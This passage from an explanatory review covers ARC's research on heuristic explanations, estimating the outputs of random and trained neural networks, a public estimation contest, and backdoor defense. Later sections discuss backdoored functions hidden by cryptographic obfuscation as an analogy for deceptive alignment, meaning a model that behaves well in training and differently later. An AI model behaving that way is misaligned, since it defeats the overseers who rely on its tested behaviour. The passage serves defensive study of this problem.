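where z₁ and z₂ are normally distributed with correlation k. For the common function ReLU, which never averages zero, a correlation of 0.5 rises to 0.61, 0.68 and 0.74 over the next three layers. All inputs eventually look alike to such a network. If one subtracts about 0.4 from ReLU so that it averages zero, the correlation instead falls to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29, and it continues towards zero. The S-shaped function tanh averages zero without any adjustment.

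Dunbar and Aaronson then stated a conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. The rare property is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs of 1s and −1s gives an output in which all n numbers are negative. V must meet the same conditions as before.

As printed, however, the property isn't rare. A random output is all negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so we should expect about one such output among 2ⁿ inputs, and the chance of there being none is again about 37%. V can't accept those 37% of random networks and also reject 99% of all random networks. The mistake looks easy to repair by making the property concern only half of the output numbers. We would then expect about 2^(n/2) inputs to violate it, and the chance that none did would again be tiny.

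This estimate also treats exponentially many outputs as independent, which is a harder problem. Dunbar and Aaronson report that other researchers have proved that the dependence is exponentially small for random reversible circuits. Their result for neural networks of practical width is much weaker, and they think that matching the circuit result may take exponentially wide networks. They take no position on whether their conjecture is true. The conjecture concerns networks with random weights, so a proof would not directly cover trained ones.

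### Reasons to doubt the conjecture

According to an ARC researcher who had discussed the conjecture with several professors, many theoretical computer scientists think it is false. In the longest exchange under Neyman's post, a critic raised a doubt from logic. Kurt Gödel showed that some true statements have only astronomically long proofs, and some patterns in mathematics hold for a very long time before they break. If the two ever occurred together, the result would be a striking fact with no short explanation, and the critic thought it would itself be an enormous coincidence if that never happened.

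ARC answered that a reason doesn't have to be a proof. For instance, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians have a convincing heuristic explanation for this, but they can prove it only by assuming strong, unproved forms of the Riemann hypothesis. V only has to distinguish circuits that might have the property from random ones, so it doesn't have to check a proof either.

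The critic was not persuaded, arguing that any formal system for heuristic arguments would have blind spots of its own and that most true statements are arbitrary facts, such as that a certain small program stops after exactly 100 steps. On this view, mathematicians usually find reasons because they have the taste to study things that have them.

Hilton replied that ARC uses the length of a statement, instead of taste, to decide whether it needs an explanation. Ten bits can pick out one of 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck, and those need no explanation. A coincidence needs one only when it is too unlikely for the number of places where it could have occurred. Hilton had used the same comparison to judge explanations of his own circuit.

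P(C) passes this test easily. For n = 20, there are fewer than 10^(70,000) circuits of the size Neyman describes, and each would have the property by chance with probability 10^(−455,000), so we would not expect any of them to have it by chance. This is a good answer to the worry that something unlikely is bound to happen somewhere. It doesn't rule out circuits that have the property for a reason too long to write down, which was the critic's main point.

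There is little experimental evidence. ARC randomly sampled small reversible circuits with property P(C), and Neyman reports that the structure responsible for the property was immediately obvious. For large circuits, he relies on the same intuition as Gowers.

The conjecture could also be true without helping ARC. V can accept a circuit because of almost any irregularity, and Neyman thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than to be false for an unsatisfying reason. ARC has said that its whole agenda is based partly on its belief in the conjecture, and that a real refutation might lead it to change direction. A proof that relied on superficial irregularities would give ARC much less reason for confidence.

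The conjecture is only that an explanation exists. Vaintrob objected that cryptography can hide the reason for a circuit's behavior behind a secret key. The conjecture could still be true in such cases, because π may contain the key, but someone without the key might have no practical way to write π. To use explanations on real networks, ARC also has to assume that it can find them.

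## Wide random networks whose average output is estimated without running them

The computational no-coincidence conjecture sets no standard for how accurate an estimate should be once G has an explanation. In 2025 ARC adopted the standard that G should be at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows how deduction could do far better than sampling. Suppose a program labels a model's output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one output in a million. If an analysis of the model shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three rates separately takes about three million runs, while seeing one catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸.

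### The matching sampling principle

Estimating a network's average output by running it on N random inputs gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of a single output divided by N. ARC writes N as 1/ε², so ε = 0.01 means 10,000 runs.

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that a mechanistic estimator with a suitable explanation can always equal this. In a first version, every type of network has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π whose length is at most a fixed multiple of the length of θ. For every ε, three conditions hold:

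1. G takes at most a fixed multiple of the time needed for 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. (G(θ, π, ε) − average of M_θ(x))² ≤ ε² × variance of M_θ(x).
3. G is mechanistic.

This version is too easy to satisfy, because π can contain the answer. If a network's average output is 0.37, π could be the number 0.37, and G could copy it.

ARC therefore splits the input into a context c and a remainder x. G now has to estimate the average over x for a randomly drawn c, and π can't depend on which c comes up. The second condition becomes

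average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − average over x of M_θ(c, x))² ≤ ε² × average over c of the variance over x of M_θ(c, x).

A context c of 100 bits has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, each with its own average. π is far too short to list all these averages, so it has to contain information that helps estimate most of them. ARC doesn't ask for accuracy on every context, because c could be a program with a complicated structure that π could not describe in advance.

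The principle is limited to matching sampling because some facts have no explanation. Suppose that a circuit's output depends on just 10 of its input bits, and that its outputs for the 1,024 combinations of those bits look like coin flips. π can specify which 10 bits matter, but G still has to look up the outputs. With time for 512 runs, G checks half of the combinations and counts each of the others as 50/50, for an expected squared error of 1/8,192. Sampling with 512 runs has an expected squared error of about 1/2,048, so the gain is modest. ARC hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do much better on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones. ARC has a separate version of the principle for trained networks.

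ARC doesn't require G to verify that π is true, because someone may have searched through many settings of θ and kept one whose average output was unusual by luck. No short text could prove that the average is unusual, so π can only assert it. Requiring proof would mean giving G more time, by a factor of the length of θ, which ARC doesn't expect to be practical. ARC's confidence in π would have to come from the process that produced π.

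### What "mechanistic" means

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle isn't fully precise. Its working rule is that an estimator must never assume that behavior it hasn't examined resembles behavior it has. Michael Winer of ARC explains the rule with a question about whole numbers: what share of the numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors? (Repeated factors count, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three.)

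Give each number a value of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is then to estimate the average value. Suppose that someone checks 1,000 random numbers and finds 520 even cases and 480 odd ones, which add up to +40. A sampling estimate divides by the 1,000 numbers checked:

40 / 1,000 = 0.04, or 52% even.

A mechanistic estimate starts from the assumption that each value is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and unrelated to the others. The 1,000 results then reveal nothing about the remaining numbers, so the total is divided by all 2³⁰ of them:

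40 / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.00000004, or 50.000002% even.

Both people may choose their 1,000 numbers at random. The difference is only in what they conclude about the numbers they haven't checked.

The mechanistic estimate would be very inaccurate if its assumptions were wrong. If all 1,000 numbers had been even cases, it would still have been almost exactly 50%. Mathematicians have proved that half of all numbers are even cases in the long run, but no one has proved the independence assumption. ARC relies here on the no-coincidence principle, under which a false assumption would have a reason that someone could give the estimator as advice.

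The rule also applies to the parts of a network. If two neurons are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, a mechanistic estimator cannot assume that they are correlated in general. Winer connects the rule to deceptive alignment, because under it a model's good behavior in tests never counts as evidence about its behavior elsewhere.

### Random weights and no explanation

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) contains the most developed result under this principle. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, alternates between a linear step, which multiplies the current values by a table of weights, and an activation function, such as ReLU, which acts on each value separately. The networks in the paper have n inputs, n outputs and L hidden layers with n neurons each.

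These networks are untrained. Each weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and the inputs are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The algorithm is given the weights of one network and has to estimate that network's average output over all inputs, whereas Dunbar and Aaronson averaged over the weights.

In terms of the principle, the weights are the context c and θ is empty, so there is no explanation π. Random weights have no learned structure, such as a hidden goal. The paper therefore tests only whether deduction can compete with sampling when there is no such structure for an explanation to point out.

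### Cumulants

The algorithm, cumulant propagation, calculates a summary of each layer's values from a summary of the layer before. Christiano and colleagues introduced it in 2022 for circuits that add and multiply.

The summary consists of cumulants, written κ. The first-order cumulant κ(X) is the average of X. The second-order cumulant κ(X, Y) is the covariance of X and Y, and κ(X, X) is the variance of X. One can define higher orders by splitting a product into groups in every possible way. For two variables,

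average of XY = κ(X)κ(Y) + κ(X, Y)

and for three,

average of XYZ = κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z) + κ(X)κ(Y, Z) + κ(Y)κ(X, Z) + κ(Z)κ(X, Y) + κ(X, Y, Z).

The third-order cumulant κ(X, Y, Z) is the part of the average of XYZ that the averages and covariances of X, Y and Z don't account for. For example, let X and Y be independent coin flips worth +1 or −1, and let Z = XY. All three averages and all three covariances are 0, but XYZ always equals 1, so κ(X, Y, Z) = 1.

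The joint cumulant of a set of variables is 0 if some of them are independent of the others. Setting an unknown cumulant to 0 is therefore a form of the presumption of independence. For normally distributed variables, all cumulants of third order and above are 0, so those cumulants measure how far a distribution is from normal.

### One linear layer and one ReLU layer

A network with two inputs is enough to follow the calculation. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the first linear step be

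z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂.

The cumulants after a linear step can be computed exactly from the cumulants before it. Both averages stay at 0. The variance of z₂ is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, the same as for z₁, and their covariance is 0.6 because they share x₁.

ReLU is harder because it isn't linear. The algorithm handles it with a Hermite expansion, which rewrites a function as a sum of standard polynomials: 1, z, z² − 1 and so on. These polynomials are uncorrelated with one another when z is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. For ReLU the expansion begins

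ReLU(z) = 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1) + …

and cutting it off after any term leaves the best possible approximation of that degree, measured by average squared error.

Let a₁ and a₂ be the values after ReLU. The constant term gives their average, 0.399. The average of ReLU(z)² is 0.5, because half of the variance of z comes from positive values, so each variance is 0.5 − 0.399² ≈ 0.341. The covariance of a₁ and a₂ is a sum with one term for each polynomial. If the coefficients are h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, and r is the covariance before ReLU, then

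covariance after ReLU = h₁²r + 2h₂²r² + 6h₃²r³ + …

With r = 0.6, the first term is 0.5² × 0.6 = 0.15 and the second is about 0.029. The exact total is 0.180. The algorithm's second-order version keeps only the first term.

Let the second layer calculate y = a₁ − a₂ and the network output ReLU(y). The average of y is 0. If y were normal with standard deviation s, the average of ReLU(y) would be 0.399s. The estimates are as follows, where K is the highest cumulant order the algorithm tracks.

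| Method | Variance of y | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| K = 1, which treats a₁ and a₂ as independent | 0.682 | 0.329 |
| K = 2, which includes their covariance | 0.382 | 0.246 |
| Exact calculation | 0.322 | 0.178 |

Including the covariance removes more than half of the error, but the estimate is still 38% too high, mainly because y is far from normal. In about 35% of cases, z₁ and z₂ are both negative, which makes y exactly 0. The approximation is much better in a network with hundreds of neurons per layer, because each new value is a sum of hundreds of terms, and such sums are usually close to normal.

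Width also makes it safer to drop the later terms of the covariance formula. Two different neurons typically have a covariance of around 1/√n, or 1/16 at width 256, and the second term depends on its square. But for a neuron's covariance with itself, r is 1, so width doesn't shrink the later terms. The first term alone would give a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.341, so the algorithm calculates variances exactly. For odd K, it also keeps one number that summarizes the next order, such as the average variance when K = 1. When Wu and colleagues removed both refinements, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

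### The two theorems

For a fixed number of layers, the algorithm's mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width n grows. Raising K makes the algorithm more accurate but slower, since there are about n³ third-order cumulants and n⁴ fourth-order ones.

The baseline in the theorems is sampling, which needs about 1/ε² runs to reach a mean squared error of order ε². Each run takes about n² operations per layer, so the total time is of order n²/ε².

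- **Theorem 1.** For any fixed number of layers and any polynomial activation functions, there is an estimator G(θ, ε) whose mean squared error for each output is of order ε² and whose running time is of order n²/ε². This holds as n grows, provided that ε doesn't shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n.
- **Theorem 2.** If ε² is also at most of order 1/n², the running time can be reduced to order n/ε².

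The basic algorithm thus matches sampling, and a faster version beats it by a factor of n. The faster version compresses each table of cumulants from the third order on by a factor of n, without changing the answer.

The gain is larger at some precisions. With K = 3, the faster version takes time of order n³ and has an error of order 1/n³. Sampling would need n³ runs, or n⁵ operations, to reach that error. The theorem guarantees a smaller gain because it also covers target errors that fall between those of two orders, where the algorithm must use the higher order.

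Both theorems concern the average over random weights, so they give no guarantee for any particular network. They also don't cover ReLU, which isn't a polynomial, although the authors expect that further work could extend the proofs to it. The theorems treat the number of layers as fixed, so the constants they leave out can grow quickly with depth.

### How the algorithm performed

The experiments used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. For each configuration, Wu and colleagues averaged the errors over five random networks. They obtained the reference values from about 17 billion sampled inputs per network and compared methods by the number of arithmetic operations.

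At width 256 with two hidden layers, the faster version's error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with the same number of operations. With four hidden layers, the advantage was usually between 10 and 100, and in some cases more than 100. A more evenly spread form of sampling, called quasi-Monte Carlo, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. Networks with two other activation functions, GELU and tanh, gave similar results. (For these functions the program evaluates some one-dimensional averages at 100 fixed points, which the authors concede is arguably not mechanistic.)

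The estimates become less accurate with depth. At eight hidden layers, the fourth-order version was less accurate than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, and their measurements roughly fit this. For K = 3, doubling the depth would then make the error eight times larger, whereas sampling error doesn't grow with depth. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse.

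The advantage is also generally smaller when measured in seconds instead of operations, because a few inefficient steps took up most of the program's time. The program still beat sampling by this measure on networks with two hidden layers. The operation counts also leave out redundant work that a better implementation would avoid.

### Rare outputs and training

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the algorithm could estimate small probabilities. They replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. The third-order version of the algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs.

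Sampling fails at probabilities below about 1 in 5,695. Most estimates are 0 in that range, and an occasional hit makes the estimate far too high, so always guessing 0 gives a smaller average error. At probabilities 100 times lower (about two in a million), cumulant propagation still had a relative error below 30%. It remained the best method tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower. Beyond that, no method did much better than guessing 0.

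One of the alternatives used samples to estimate the mean and variance of the value before the threshold, then assumed a normal distribution. Adding the third-order cumulant made this method more accurate, and calculating that cumulant from the weights worked better than estimating it from samples. These rare outputs lie in the tail of a smooth, nearly normal distribution, which is a different problem from the rare outputs of language models or of a model built to misbehave on one particular signal.

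The estimates can also guide training. In distillation, a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher". The authors used a random teacher of width 16 and a student of width 8, each with four hidden layers. They treated the two as one large network and calculated the average squared difference between their outputs, A and B, from the cumulants:

average of (A − B)² = (average of A − average of B)² + variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B.

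Over 256 training steps, the student learned to imitate the teacher without ever processing an input. However, ordinary training on 36 samples per step, which took the same amount of computation, worked slightly better. One likely reason is that the student stops being random as it learns, so the theory no longer applies to it. Another is that sampling errors vary from step to step and partly cancel, while the errors from cumulant propagation tend to be in the same direction.

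The main interest is in dangers that ordinary training would miss. If a disastrous event is so rare that it never occurs in the training samples, ordinary training can't teach a model to avoid it. Training on a calculated probability of the event could, but the distillation experiment didn't include an event that rare and disastrous.

### Products of random functions

Before turning to networks, ARC solved the simpler problem of finding the probability that a random direction x in n-dimensional space makes an angle of at most 90° with each of k random directions v₁, …, vₖ. The directions within 90° of each vᵢ fill half of the space, so this probability is the fraction of the space where all k half-spaces overlap. It also equals the probability that every neuron in a random ReLU layer outputs 0.

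Let hᵢ(x) be 1 if x lies in the half-space of vᵢ and 0 otherwise. The answer is the average of the product h₁h₂…hₖ. ARC's algorithm multiplies in one factor at a time. After each step, it replaces the result with its best low-degree polynomial approximation, because the product would otherwise soon become too complicated to handle.

For two directions whose angle has a cosine of 0.6, assuming independence gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25. A polynomial of degree 1 adds a correction of 0.6/(2π) ≈ 0.095, which brings the estimate to 0.345, close to the exact answer of 0.352. In general, the degree is the largest d for which nᵈ is at most 1/ε², so the number of coefficients is roughly the same as the number of runs sampling would use. Finding the best polynomial by ordinary regression would take time of order 1/ε⁴. Using Hermite polynomials reduces this to about 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors.

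The same approach works for other averages of random products, and ARC lists two:

- A CNF formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ OR NOT x₂ OR x₃", all of which must be true. The share of true-or-false assignments that satisfy the formula is the average of a product with one factor for each clause. ARC can estimate this share for random formulas.
- A permanent adds up products of entries, so dividing it by the number of products gives an average. ARC can estimate it for matrices whose entries are randomly +1 or −1.

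These methods match sampling only on average over random instances. In 2025, ARC still had no general solution for half-spaces whose directions are random but more likely to point some ways than others.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC started a public contest with AIcrowd, a platform for machine learning competitions, to find better algorithms for deep random networks. ARC allowed both "white-box" methods, which use a network's weights, and "black-box" methods, which use only its outputs. It strongly expected the best possible algorithm to avoid sampling entirely.

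Contestants submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average value of every neuron, but only the last layer counts toward the score. AIcrowd multiplies the squared error by the share of the computing budget that the program used, and lower scores are better. It sets a minimum for this share so that inaccurate programs can't win by using very little compute. Contestants may use language models to write their programs, and winners must publish their code under an open-source license, according to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording*.

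The networks have changed from phase to phase, as AIcrowd describes in *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

| | Width | Layers | Operations allowed per network | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | none |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | $50,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 × 10¹² | $100,000 |

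Each budget is enough for roughly 65,000 ordinary runs of the network.

The results of Phase 1 went against ARC's expectation. AIcrowd reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. The most detailed account is *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), an unofficial survey of the published methods by a contestant who used a language model to help compile it.

Many strong entries replaced random inputs with a fixed set of directions spread very evenly through space. The full set has 66,048 directions, made up of 129 groups of 256 perpendicular directions and their opposites. The cosine of the angle between any two directions from different groups is 1/16 or −1/16. skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, describes an entry of this type that scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling. Part of the gain came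 from using less computation, since the error was only 2.7 times smaller. Such a method isn't mechanistic by ARC's rule, because it assumes that the untested directions resemble the tested ones.

The next table gives public results from Phase 1 in units of 10⁻⁸.

| Method | Squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, for reference | 64.7 | 64.7 |
| Fixed directions (skye_nygaard) | 24.2 | 15.5 |
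| Fixed directions with a correction calculated from the weights (Team Puffi) | 18.9 | 9.1 |
| Improved cumulant propagation (Team Puffi) | 266 | 165 |
| Leading entry, method unpublished (ednacob) | 3.6 | 1.8 |

Team Puffi's cumulant method had 77% less error than ARC's third-order algorithm on the same networks, but about eight times as much error as fixed directions. jamesrahenry concludes that purely analytic methods were not competitive in Phase 1. They were more useful as a supplement. Team Puffi calculated the average values at the ninth layer from the weights, compared them with the averages from its fixed directions, and used the difference to correct the final estimate, which reduced the error by about 18%.

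Among the published methods, white-box estimation alone did not beat improved sampling, and Team Puffi's version also did worse than plain sampling. The leading entry, whose method is unpublished, may be an exception. Another contestant proved that, for an idealized network of infinite width, no fixed set of up to 66,048 positively weighted inputs can do noticeably better than the evenly spread directions. The leading entry's error is about five times smaller than that contestant's, so its program may be adapting to the weights, but nobody else can tell whether it is mechanistic until the method is published.

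The public scores should also be treated with some caution. Before Phase 1 closed, the organizers removed two entries with implausibly low errors, and one contestant disclosed that an entry had benefited from a flaw in the operation counter. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed out an entry whose operation count varied across the 50 public networks but was identical on all 50 private ones, which may be a sign of tuning to the public set. In early October 2026 AIcrowd was still re-evaluating the Phase 1 entries and had not announced any winners.

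The Phase 1 networks were an especially hard case for cumulant propagation. Their ratio of depth to width, L/n, was 1/8, compared with 1/64 for the four-layer networks on which ARC's algorithm had done well. If the error of order-K propagation scales as (L/n)ᴷ, as conjectured, the third-order error would be 512 times larger than for those four-layer networks. For Phase 2, AIcrowd made the networks wider and shallower to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive, which brings the ratio back to 1/64. A win for these methods in Phase 2 would therefore show that they work at that ratio, but it wouldn't show that ARC has solved the problem of depth.

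To use the faster third-order algorithm in Phase 2, contestants would also have to reduce the number of operations it needs. The largest term in ARC's operation count for it is 30n³L², which comes to about 8 × 10¹² operations in Phase 2, almost four times the budget. Submissions close on 17 October 2026, and the final ranking will depend on networks that no contestant has seen.

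## Trained networks and the search for explanations during training

ARC's results for cumulant propagation concern networks with random weights, which have no learned structure. Training makes estimation harder because it adjusts the weights to work together.

Suppose 10,000 neurons each carry a faint trace of an input feature, with strength +0.01 in half of them and −0.01 in the other half. A neuron in the next layer adds up their values with weights of +1 or −1. If those weights are random, the traces mostly cancel and leave a total of around 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. If the feature is useful, training can match every weight to the sign of its trace, and the total becomes 0.01 × 10,000 = 100. An estimator that ignored the traces because they are negligible in a random network would miss this strong signal in the trained one.

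### Explaining a network while it trains

The basic matching sampling principle is that a mechanistic estimator G can do at least as well as sampling, given a suitable explanation π. ARC concedes that this is not very useful on its face, because it doesn't imply that anyone can find π. ARC therefore has a second version of the principle, called "train and explain".

Let T be the training algorithm. It turns a random seed s, which determines the starting weights and the choice of training examples, into the finished weights θ. ARC's conjecture is that every T has an explaining algorithm E, which receives the same seed, writes π, and takes at most a fixed multiple of the time that T takes. G has to meet the same conditions as in the basic principle, except that its error is now averaged over the seed s as well as the context c. With θ = T(s) and π = E(s), the accuracy condition becomes

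average over c and s of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − average over x of M_θ(c, x))² ≤ ε² × average over c and s of the variance over x of M_θ(c, x).

Because E has the seed, it can follow the training run step by step and add to π as training adds structure to the weights. If E takes as long as T, training and explaining a network takes twice as much computation as training alone, which ARC considers well worthwhile to avoid a catastrophe. The accuracy condition is an average over training runs, so it doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate for any particular network.

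ARC's two main bets are that good explanations exist and that gradient descent can find them. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned as executive director in 2026, calls the second bet riskier. Mathematicians discover surprising facts by hand and have usually managed to explain them by hand. Gradient descent now discovers much more complicated behavior, so Christiano hopes it can also find the explanations. He puts the chance that this works at less than 50%, and the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

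The Hadamard conjecture is one awkward case for heuristic arguments in mathematics. The conjecture is that for every multiple of 4, there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe it, but David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, reports that he and his colleagues looked for a simple heuristic argument for it and found none.

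Matolcsi also raises two practical difficulties. The first is that companies often build new models by further training an old one, and E can't observe a training run that finished years ago. He thought ARC might have to ask a company to start from scratch. The second is that a language model spends most of its training learning to predict the next word. During that time, E would have to find an explanation of why the predictions are good that is general enough to adapt later to any question about safety.

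### A two-layer network with a trained second layer

In 2025, ARC made its first serious attempt to match sampling on a trained network. The network has n₀ inputs, one very wide hidden layer of n₁ neurons, and a single output. The first layer's weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the second layer's. ARC wants to match sampling for any choice of second-layer weights. It also wants an algorithm that turns a complete record of training into π in time proportional to the record's length.

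Let f(x) be the weighted sum that enters the final activation function. Given the average, variance and higher cumulants of f, G could calculate the network's average output. Cumulant propagation is unreliable here because it drops the high-order cumulants, which may be the largest in a trained network.

ARC instead approximates f by a polynomial, written in the same Hermite polynomials that it uses for random networks. With a single normally distributed input x, a simple case would be

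f(x) = ax + b(x² − 1).

This f has a mean of 0, a variance of a² + 2b² and a third-order cumulant of 6a²b + 8b³. With many inputs, a becomes a list of numbers and b a square table. The terms of each cumulant are products of these lists and tables, summed over the indices they share. The coefficients of degree d fill a table with n₀ᵈ entries.

The explanation π consists of these tables. For a network with 20 inputs, the tables of degree 1, 2 and 3 have 20, 400 and 8,000 entries, or 8,420 in total. If the hidden layer has 10,000 neurons, the tables take up less space than the 10,000 trained weights. In general, ARC finds that the tables fit in π if 1/ε², the number of runs sampling would use, is smaller than n₁. ARC also believes that E can learn the tables during training. This is plausible because f is a weighted sum of the hidden neurons, so any change in the weights changes the tables in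 direct proportion.

G still has to calculate the cumulants from the tables, a problem ARC has not solved. Each cumulant is an infinite sum, with one term for every way of joining copies of the tables. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, G can approximate the sum by brute force in the time allowed. If it is merely large, G needs a faster way to multiply the tables and a way to identify which terms are too small to matter. In 2025, ARC reported substantial partial progress but warned that the finished algorithm might be so complicated that it would run slower than sampling in practice.

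Even a complete solution would cover only networks in which training adjusts a single weighted sum. Michael Winer of ARC wrote in 2026 that the organization did not fully understand any non-trivial problem about explaining structure, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

Another approach is to try to explain very small trained networks completely by hand. ARC's *AlgZoo* contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform four kinds of simple task. ARC has focused mostly on those that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

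These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and reuse the same weights at every step:

new hidden values = ReLU(A × old hidden values + b × next number).

After the network reads the last number, another set of weights converts the hidden values into a score for each position. A network with 16 hidden neurons that reads ten numbers has 256 weights in A, 16 in b and 160 for the scores, for a total of 432.

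| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | ARC's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | about 99.99% | Full explanation, far more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling, probably a full explanation |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial explanation, no estimate that matches sampling |

ARC explained the ten-parameter network by checking each region of the input space. The 32-parameter network is already deep enough that ARC would not count such a check as understanding, so ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights, which let one calculation cover several regions. ARC also used what it had learned to build an improved network by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

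For the 432-parameter network, ARC worked out what five of the 16 hidden neurons do. After the network reads 0.5, 1.2, 0.7 and 2.0, one neuron holds approximately 1.2, the largest number before the latest one. Another holds 0.8, the amount by which the latest number exceeds that number. The other three hold the largest number so far minus the latest number, but one leaves out the second-latest number when finding the largest, and another leaves out the third-latest.

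Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the maximum then falls to the second-largest. ARC used this to build a 99% accurate network by hand, which calculates the maximum with each of the ten numbers left out in turn. But this network has 22 hidden neurons, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to them. Most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have many strong connections, and ARC did not work out how the errors in its approximate descriptions add up.

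ARC published the network and challenged readers to estimate its accuracy mechanistically, at least as well as sampling can. Several readers found further patterns in the hidden values. One reported that removing almost any neuron dramatically lowers the accuracy, so a complete explanation can't leave out many neurons. ARC asked that reader to deduce the correlations from the weights instead of observing them, and to use the result to estimate the accuracy.

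In a comment under *Returning to ARC*, another person claims to have calculated the accuracy exactly from the weights. The code was private, so the claim is unconfirmed. The reported figure also matches a sampled estimate to all six decimal places. Sampling has random errors, so this match suggests that both figures came from the same samples. In the same discussion, ARC wrote that it could not yet succeed even for the simplest networks by its own standard, and that explaining the *AlgZoo* networks would be a huge milestone.

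### Obfuscated programs and backdoors

ARC studied these small networks after training had finished. The final weights might not be enough to explain a network in general, because it is probably possible to obfuscate a program, which means rewriting it so that its code is useless for understanding how it works. Winer notes that most cryptographers believe one form, called indistinguishability obfuscation, is possible. With this form, if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, nobody can feasibly tell which of them an obfuscated version came from.

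Christiano, Hilton and colleagues examined what this means for hidden behavior in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). They describe a game in which an attacker changes a function's output on one input, the trigger, while leaving it the same on almost all others. A defender receives a function and an input, and must decide whether the input is a trigger. The trigger is chosen at random, not by the attacker.

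The defender can always try to relearn the function. This means running the suspect function on random inputs, training a new function on the results, and comparing the two on the input in question. Random inputs will almost certainly miss the changed outputs, so the new function will probably give the original answer on the trigger. Functions that are easy to learn are therefore easy to defend. The paper's main results compare the two tasks:

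- If there is no limit on computation, defense is exactly as hard as learning.
- With limited computation, any class of functions that one can learn efficiently can also be defended efficiently, but the reverse isn't true.
- If indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, no efficient defense works for all circuits of polynomial size.

Decision trees are an example where defense is easier than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input, and the results determine its output. If all inputs are equally likely, few of them go through a very long series of tests. An attacker who wants to change very few outputs has to put the change at the end of a long series, because a change at the end of a short one would affect too many inputs. The defender can look for the change by counting the tests an input goes through, without relearning the tree.

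Circuits are different because they can contain cryptography. An attacker can start with a function whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. It is possible to make a modified key that works for every input except one, the trigger, and gives no clue about the missing output. The attacker writes a program that uses the modified key for the other inputs and returns a fixed answer for the trigger, then obfuscates the program. The defender can't tell whether the fixed answer is the original output or its opposite, or even that the program contains a fixed answer.

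ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares the backdoored function to a model that behaves well in training so that it can behave differently later. ARC acknowledges that the results are relevant only to the extent that this analogy holds. The theorem rules out any method that is guaranteed to find every backdoor from the finished weights alone. But the attacker in the game deliberately uses cryptography, and the theorem doesn't show that gradient descent would produce anything similar.

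Watching training could avoid this problem, because someone who observed the attacker at work would see the trigger before obfuscation hid it. Similarly, Winer and his colleagues at ARC want to record new structure as training adds it to the weights. They believe this is necessary for any estimate that has to withstand a model optimized to defeat it.

Winer wants π to gain every fact that the model learns. For example, a model might discover a chemical that improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer, and humans might not know about the damage. If π also contains that fact, G's estimate of the risk can take it into account. Winer expects that extracting all such facts from a finished model would be infeasible, but that extracting them during training is probably possible. He agrees that it is "very loosely correct" to describe this plan as training a second model that is known to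 be honest.

ARC doesn't yet know how to write such facts down. Winer's best guess is that π should be some kind of compressed description of the network. AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, shows why compression alone isn't enough. The rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed determine its weights, so a short program can reproduce them, but only by repeating the whole training run. Winer suggests that π could contain a series of programs, each longer than the one before but faster to run.

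### Explanations that the estimator has to trust

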